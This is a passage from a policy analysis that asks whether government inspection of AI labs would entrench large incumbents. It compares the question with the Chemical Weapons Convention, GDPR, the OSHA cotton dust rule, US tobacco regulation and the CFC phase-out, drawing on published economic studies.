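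Trade limits explain why companies wanted the Senate to ratify a treaty that was about to take effect anyway, but they don't explain as well why the industry had supported the negotiations for so long. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1996) suspected that companies hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Accusations of this kind outraged Webber, who said his industry had long supported strict export controls. But the suspicion had some basis, because the Office of Technology Assessment had written that the prospect of freer trade with other members gave the industry "a strong incentive" to support the treaty. Companies that make pesticides and medicines also have reason to avoid any association with nerve gas, and their executives may have disliked chemical weapons.

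The manufacturers' association said "We helped write the provisions", and Gomez fears the AI labs will have the same influence. But Biden credited the industry with thresholds and exemptions that protected small businesses as well as large ones. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would have opposed these. The large companies also served their own interests by helping to draft rules on confidential information that protected their secrets.

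### What happened afterwards

The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26. Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that applied the treaty to private companies, and the first declarations under the new rules came in February 2000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

Officials usually chose the most lenient reading of the treaty. For one Schedule 2 chemical with a threshold of 100 kilograms, they decided to count each plant on a site separately. A site whose three plants made 90, 30 and 10 kilograms would not have to declare anything, although it made 130 kilograms in total. Eighteen respondents sent about 400 comments on the draft rules, and none discussed the government's analysis of small firms. Small firms may not have been worried, or Helms may have been right that they had never heard of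 the treaty.

The Commerce Department believed that most of the covered companies were substantial businesses, but it had no estimate of how many were small. In 2005 it searched the rules its export bureau had issued between April 1996 and October 2000 for any with a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small firms. It found only the chemical treaty rules, according to the Federal Register's *Review Under Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2005). This is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance in 1997 that the effect on small business would be negligible. However, the search was meant to select rules for review, and its result does not show that any firm had closed.

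The paperwork appears to have been heavier than officials forecast. In 1999 they expected about 2,000 firms to spend a total of 11,656 hours on it in the first year, or roughly 6 hours each. A 2025 Commerce Department notice, which PolicyRisk summarises, estimates 15,815 hours a year for 725 respondents, or about 22 hours each, which is still less than three working days.

The drop from 2,000 firms to 725 respondents does not mean that the treaty drove 1,275 companies out of business. The department called the first number a very rough estimate and did not know how many companies its exemptions would remove. Some firms will also have merged, moved abroad or changed products for unrelated reasons. A proper test would compare small producers just above the thresholds with similar firms just below them, before and after 2000. Without one, the low cost of complying is a good reason to doubt that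 many firms left because of the treaty, though a few may have.

In the treaty's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection, the kind Spears and Bailey feared most. In the late 2010s, inspectors carried out 241 routine industrial inspections a year worldwide, among several thousand sites.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Johnson's worry about secrets applies well to AI. A small developer that depends on one unusual training method is in much the same position as Dixie. But the large labs also have valuable secrets, as Anthropic's redactions suggest, whereas the makers of ethylene could buy their technology from an engineering company. Inspection may therefore threaten large and small developers more equally than it did in the chemical industry.

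The thresholds are a less reliable guide for AI. Making 200 tonnes of a chemical does not get ten times cheaper every year, so a small producer in 1997 could be fairly sure of staying below the threshold, but an AI startup can't be. Exempting small producers may also be more dangerous in AI, because a small developer's model can be copied without limit. Forbes complained that a terrorist could make poison gas in a bathtub, but a bathtub yields a limited amount.

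Chemical inspectors also have much less power than some AI inspectors would. They check that a factory isn't secretly making weapons, but don't decide whether its ordinary products are safe enough to sell. The American law does not even let the government stop a company from making Schedule 1 chemicals. The treaty's low costs therefore give some idea of how a yearly audit like the one in Illinois might affect small firms, but not of how a regime that could delay or block a release would. Chemical inspectors also have lists of banned substances and instruments that can identify them. AI evaluators have nothing comparable, so a government's promise that AI inspection will be cheap deserves less trust.

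The chemical companies' main commercial motive does not apply to AI labs, because there is no AI treaty that would penalise American labs if their government stayed out, so the labs' support for inspection needs some other explanation. If governments agreed on a treaty with trade limits like those in the chemical convention, even a lab that disliked inspectors might want its own country to join. Seventy-two countries had ratified the chemical convention at the time of the hearings, and it had 178 members by March 2006, although trade was only one of their reasons for joining.

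The two industries also differ in where the smaller companies stand. In 1997 an association of mostly small chemical makers supported the treaty, which is some of the best evidence that its inspections did not seriously threaten them. The investors who speak for AI startups have mostly fought inspection laws. They may be exaggerating the danger, as some of the treaty's opponents did, but the labs cannot yet point to similar support from the firms that inspection is said to exclude.

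## Whether costly rules entrenched incumbents in other industries

The chemical weapons treaty cost most companies too little to show what an expensive rule would do to competition. Four other rules cost much more: Europe's data protection law, an American limit on cotton dust, the 2009 American tobacco law and the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the privacy and cotton cases, researchers have tried to measure what established firms gained or lost. In the tobacco and ozone cases, the leading company openly supported the rule. Economists and journalists study such cases partly because somebody suspects that a large firm benefited, so these four probably exaggerate how often that happens.

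### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies collect, use and share personal data, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these suppliers handle data about the site's visitors. A website could therefore reduce its legal risk by dropping some suppliers.

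Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used just before the GDPR's May 2018 deadline and at intervals through the rest of the year. A week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down from 14.5, and websites had mostly kept the big ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and another advertising supplier, and dropped only one of the two, kept Google's about 99% of the time.

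The concentration score is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The score for all suppliers rose from 146 to 171, or about 17%, and the score for advertising suppliers rose from 348 to 436, or 25%.

The top two suppliers' combined share rose from 9.8% to 10.5%, but the total number of links between websites and suppliers fell by about 14%, so even the top two lost roughly 8% of their links. The study shows that the law hurt small suppliers more than large ones, but it has no data on prices or profits, so it does not establish that the large ones gained.

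The effect did not clearly last. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and concentration had returned to their starting levels, except in advertising, which was still about 6% more concentrated. Websites may have relaxed because regulators did not fine anyone over these practices until December 2020. The industry was also growing quickly, which could have hidden a continuing effect of the law.

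Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the law also covers foreign websites that target Europeans. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Peukert and colleagues found that even websites the law didn't cover cut their links to suppliers, and that Google gained market share while most of its competitors lost share.

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2026), in *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking*, compared EU publishers with a control group of publishers outside the EU. According to HEC Paris, their data ran from 12 months before the law took effect to 20 months after. They estimated that the law left each EU publisher with about four fewer trackers, a reduction of almost 15%. In the 2024 version of the paper, suppliers with high market shares lost about two trackers per site and smaller ones lost almost none, so the law did not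 increase concentration. If the foreign publishers also changed their behaviour because of the law, as Peukert and colleagues' results suggest, the comparison misses part of the law's effect. It is fairly well established that concentration rose in the short term, but not that the rise lasted.

The evidence on newcomers comes from mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage, so users lost little. The drop in new apps may have mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total, which suggests that the law discouraged good ideas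 along with bad ones.

Kollnig and Binns (2022) objected in *Response* that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no comparable drop. Some of Janßen and colleagues' figures support this objection. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of the apps by EU developers disappeared, as did 38% to 50% of those from six distant countries, including Japan and India. This could be because the law affected developers everywhere or because Google was removing apps everywhere.

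The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because the number of new apps halved on Apple's store too. The decline began on both stores before the law took effect, so developers may have been anticipating the law or the market may have been maturing. The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app it had already developed. So the law kept some apps off the market, but the survey can't show that the law halved the number of new apps.

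Google and Facebook did not plan this outcome. The large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the law while European legislators were drafting it. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reports that most, but not all, economic research on the law has found harm to firms, and stresses that a suitable control group is hard to find.

### Cotton dust and share prices

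Textile workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on the dust. Mills had four years to install ventilation, change work practices and replace much of their machinery, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard*. The textile industry sued and lost in the Supreme Court in June 1981.

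In *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982), Maloney and McCormick nevertheless concluded that the rule had raised the value of textile producers. A rule can have this effect even in an industry without a dominant firm. Salop and Scheffman later showed that a firm too small to influence the price can profit from a rule that raises its rivals' costs, because those higher costs may push up the market price.

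Their evidence came from an event study, which uses share prices to estimate how much investors think an event has changed a company's value. The researcher starts by estimating how the company's shares usually move with the stock market:

normal return = a + b × market return,

where a and b come from a period unaffected by the event. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. Suppose a is 0 and b is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% on the day of a court ruling and the company's shares fall by 2%, the normal return is 1.2% and the abnormal return is −3.2%. Provided that no other news affected the company that day, investors seem to think the ruling reduced its value by about 3%.

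*Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) compares the two main studies of the cotton dust rule. Maloney and McCormick looked at the monthly returns of 14 textile firms during 1980, the year the standard came into effect, and found positive abnormal returns for makers of both cotton and man-made fibres. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, used daily returns around 17 events in the rule's development. No single event had a significant effect, but the combined results suggested that the industry had either lost value or been unaffected, with a best estimate that cotton firms had lost about 23% of their market value. Larger firms had no advantage.

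Part of the disagreement comes from measuring share returns over months instead of days. Suppose unrelated news typically moves a share by 2 percentage points a day. Over 21 trading days, the typical movement is about 9 points (2 × √21). An effect of 3 points might stand out on a single day but would be hard to see in a monthly return. The gains Maloney and McCormick found could therefore reflect other good news for textile firms in 1980.

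The choice of events matters too, because share prices react only to surprises. Suppose a rule would reduce a firm's value from 100 to 80, and investors already think there is an 80% chance that the courts will uphold it. The shares will trade at 84 before the ruling and fall by less than 5% after it, although the rule costs the firm 20% of its value. Adding up many events captures more of the total but also adds the noise from each day, which is why Hughes and colleagues could not rule out a very small loss.

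Their conclusion is still the more convincing. Freedman and Stagliano (1991), in *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures*, also found that cotton textile shares fell on news of the Supreme Court ruling. If the mills had expected to profit from the rule, they would have had little reason to fight it all the way to the Supreme Court. American mills also competed with imports from countries where the rule did not apply, so they could not raise their prices much.

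It is less certain that large firms had no advantage over small ones. McAfee and Williams (1988), in *Can Event Studies Detect Anticompetitive Mergers?*, used an event study to examine a merger they already knew had harmed competition, and found no sign of the harm. A diversified company's share price may hardly move when one of its businesses gains. For the same reason, Google's share price would be a poor guide to what it might gain from AI inspection.

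Feroz and colleagues found some evidence that the rule favoured large firms. Between 1974 and 1991, the number of small textile firms in their data fell by 43%, from 81 to 46, while the number of large ones fell by 24%, from 21 to 16. But the rates would have been about the same if four more large firms had left. Of the 40 firms lost, 15 had gone by 1980, before the Supreme Court upheld the rule, and growing imports were pushing firms out throughout the period.

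Viscusi (1985), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that the rule had also improved workers' health as expected, at a much lower cost than predicted. He still thought the benefits were worth far less than the cost, and that cheaper methods could have achieved similar results.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of all American cigarettes in the 2000s and spent much of the decade asking Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Congress gave the agency that power in June 2009. The law restricts advertising, bans cigarette flavours other than menthol, and requires companies to get the agency's permission before selling a new product. Products already on the market on February 15, 2007 could stay there without review.

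Philip Morris's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". A smaller brand needs advertising or new products to win smokers away from Marlboro, and the law limited both. Reynolds and Lorillard later challenged the advertising rules in court, and Philip Morris did not join them. There was some evidence for the rivals' concern, since several earlier studies that Johnson and colleagues cite had found that advertising restrictions made the cigarette market more concentrated.

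Philip Morris did not gain the market share its rivals had feared. It still sold about half of American cigarettes in 2019, in a market that had shrunk by about 30% in ten years. Lorillard's share grew from about 12% to about 15% by 2014 because its main brand, Newport, was a menthol cigarette and the law exempted menthol. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, which concentrated the market more than any change in Philip Morris's share did. These figures only compare the market before and after the law, without a control group. Philip Morris might have lost ground if its rivals had been freer to advertise, but its share had been stable for years before the law.

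The requirement to get permission for new products had a larger effect on e-cigarettes, which the FDA's rules did not cover until 2016. Before then, new companies could enter easily, and one of them, Juul, became such a threat that Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of it in 2018. Altria lost nearly all of that money. Once the rules applied, companies submitted applications for millions of products. By the end of 2024, the FDA had authorised e-cigarettes from only three makers, all owned by large tobacco companies by then. But unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, mostly from China, still sold widely. The review kept out many small firms that obeyed the law, but it did not give the large ones a protected market.

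Lawsuits against the tobacco industry gave researchers access to Philip Morris's internal documents, a kind of evidence that is rarely available in disputes over motive. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied these documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005) and concluded that the company wanted regulation to repair its public image, present itself as socially responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. These motives are selfish, but a company could have them without wanting to keep competitors out.

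### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for more than ten years before it supported them. In 1975 it had promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. But on March 4, 1988, after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

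This sequence suggests that the science influenced DuPont, but so did money. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales, and the substitutes would sell for several times the price. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont's support for regulation was a business strategy. Against this view, DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and had none ready for the mass market when it changed its position in 1986, so it was counting on being able to develop them. It also had a competitor in the new market, the British company ICI, which began commercial production of the main new refrigerant in 1990, about as early as DuPont did.

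The American rules did protect existing producers in another way. Each company received a production quota based on how much it had made in 1986, so a newcomer could not enter without buying somebody else's quota. As the quotas shrank, prices were bound to rise, and the quota holders stood to make very large profits. Congress responded by taxing the chemicals, starting in 1990 at $1.37 a pound for the most common ones. The tax took some of that profit for the public while leaving the environmental limits in place.

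Few people now doubt that the phase-out was worthwhile. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would recover to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. But some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too, with support from Honeywell and from Chemours, the company that had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business. Both companies held patents on the next generation of replacements.

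### What separates the cases

The four rules differed in the costs they imposed, whom they spared and who was best prepared to comply.

| Rule | Main cost | Relief | Who was ready to comply | Leaders' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Legal and technical work, and lost data | Lighter record-keeping for many firms with under 250 staff | Large companies with legal staff and direct contact with users | Lobbied to weaken it |
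| Cotton dust | Machinery and ventilation | Four years to comply | Mills that had already modernised | Sued to stop it |
| Tobacco | Review of each new product, and lost advertising | Products already on sale by February 2007 | Makers of established brands | Philip Morris supported it and its rivals opposed it |
| Ozone | Developing and buying substitutes | Quotas for existing producers | A few large chemical companies | DuPont opposed it, then supported it |

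Fixed costs did the most harm to newcomers. An application to sell an e-cigarette costs about the same whether the product sells a thousand units or a million, and an app developer needs legal advice before it has any users. Cotton companies with more mills needed more ventilation and more machines, so size was less of an advantage. An AI audit is closer to a fixed cost, like the e-cigarette application.

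Relief for small firms reduces an incumbent's advantage, but relief for existing products or producers increases it, as the tobacco law and the CFC quotas did. The state AI laws spare small firms. A later law that required testing before release but exempted models already on sale would be a much stronger sign of entrenchment, because the leaders could keep selling their current models while newcomers waited for approval.

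A company also gains more if it already has the technology or method the rule requires. DuPont gained from the CFC phase-out because it could develop substitutes, but it shared the new market with ICI and others that could do the same. A law that required embedded evaluation would likewise give Anthropic a head start.

A costly rule does little to protect incumbents if their competitors can escape it. American dust rules did not apply to foreign textile mills, and the makers of unauthorised e-cigarettes ignored the FDA. Foreign developers of open-weight models could escape AI inspection in much the same way.

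None of the four cases clearly proves that a company supported a rule to exclude competitors. Philip Morris and DuPont had commercial motives, but Philip Morris's documents focus on its image and its lawsuits, and DuPont wanted to sell new products. The leaders' lobbying also did not reliably predict who would benefit. Google gained market share, at least briefly, from a law that the big technology companies had tried to weaken, while Philip Morris kept about the same share of the cigarette market under a law it had supported for years. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule will entrench it.

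### From these rules to inspection

All four rules made companies change what they sold or how they made or promoted it, while inspection by itself only makes a company show outsiders what it is doing. An audit like the one Illinois will require should therefore cost much less than replacing a mill's machinery, and it is likely to affect competition less than these rules did. The FDA's review of new tobacco products is a closer match for a regime that could block an AI model's release. It shows that small firms can find such a review very hard to pass, although the FDA was judging products that harm their users in normal use, which most AI models do not.

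The best evidence about outside checks comes from financial auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their own financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment, but companies below a size threshold could start later. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the cost reduced the market value of small companies. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's check. Iliev did not measure whether larger competitors gained from the burden on small companies.

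Inspection can also help a small firm win customers' trust, which most of these rules could not do. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large suppliers partly because they expected those suppliers to comply better with the law. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a famous lab if it had no other way to judge safety. If inspectors published comparable results for every developer, a startup with an equally safe model could prove it. Startups would lose this benefit if only the largest developers could get an inspection.

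Finally, AI changes faster than any of these industries. The rise in concentration among web suppliers mostly faded after about six months, but a disadvantage of that length could matter more in AI. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed ones, so a developer held back for six months could lose most of a model's useful life, even if competition later recovered.
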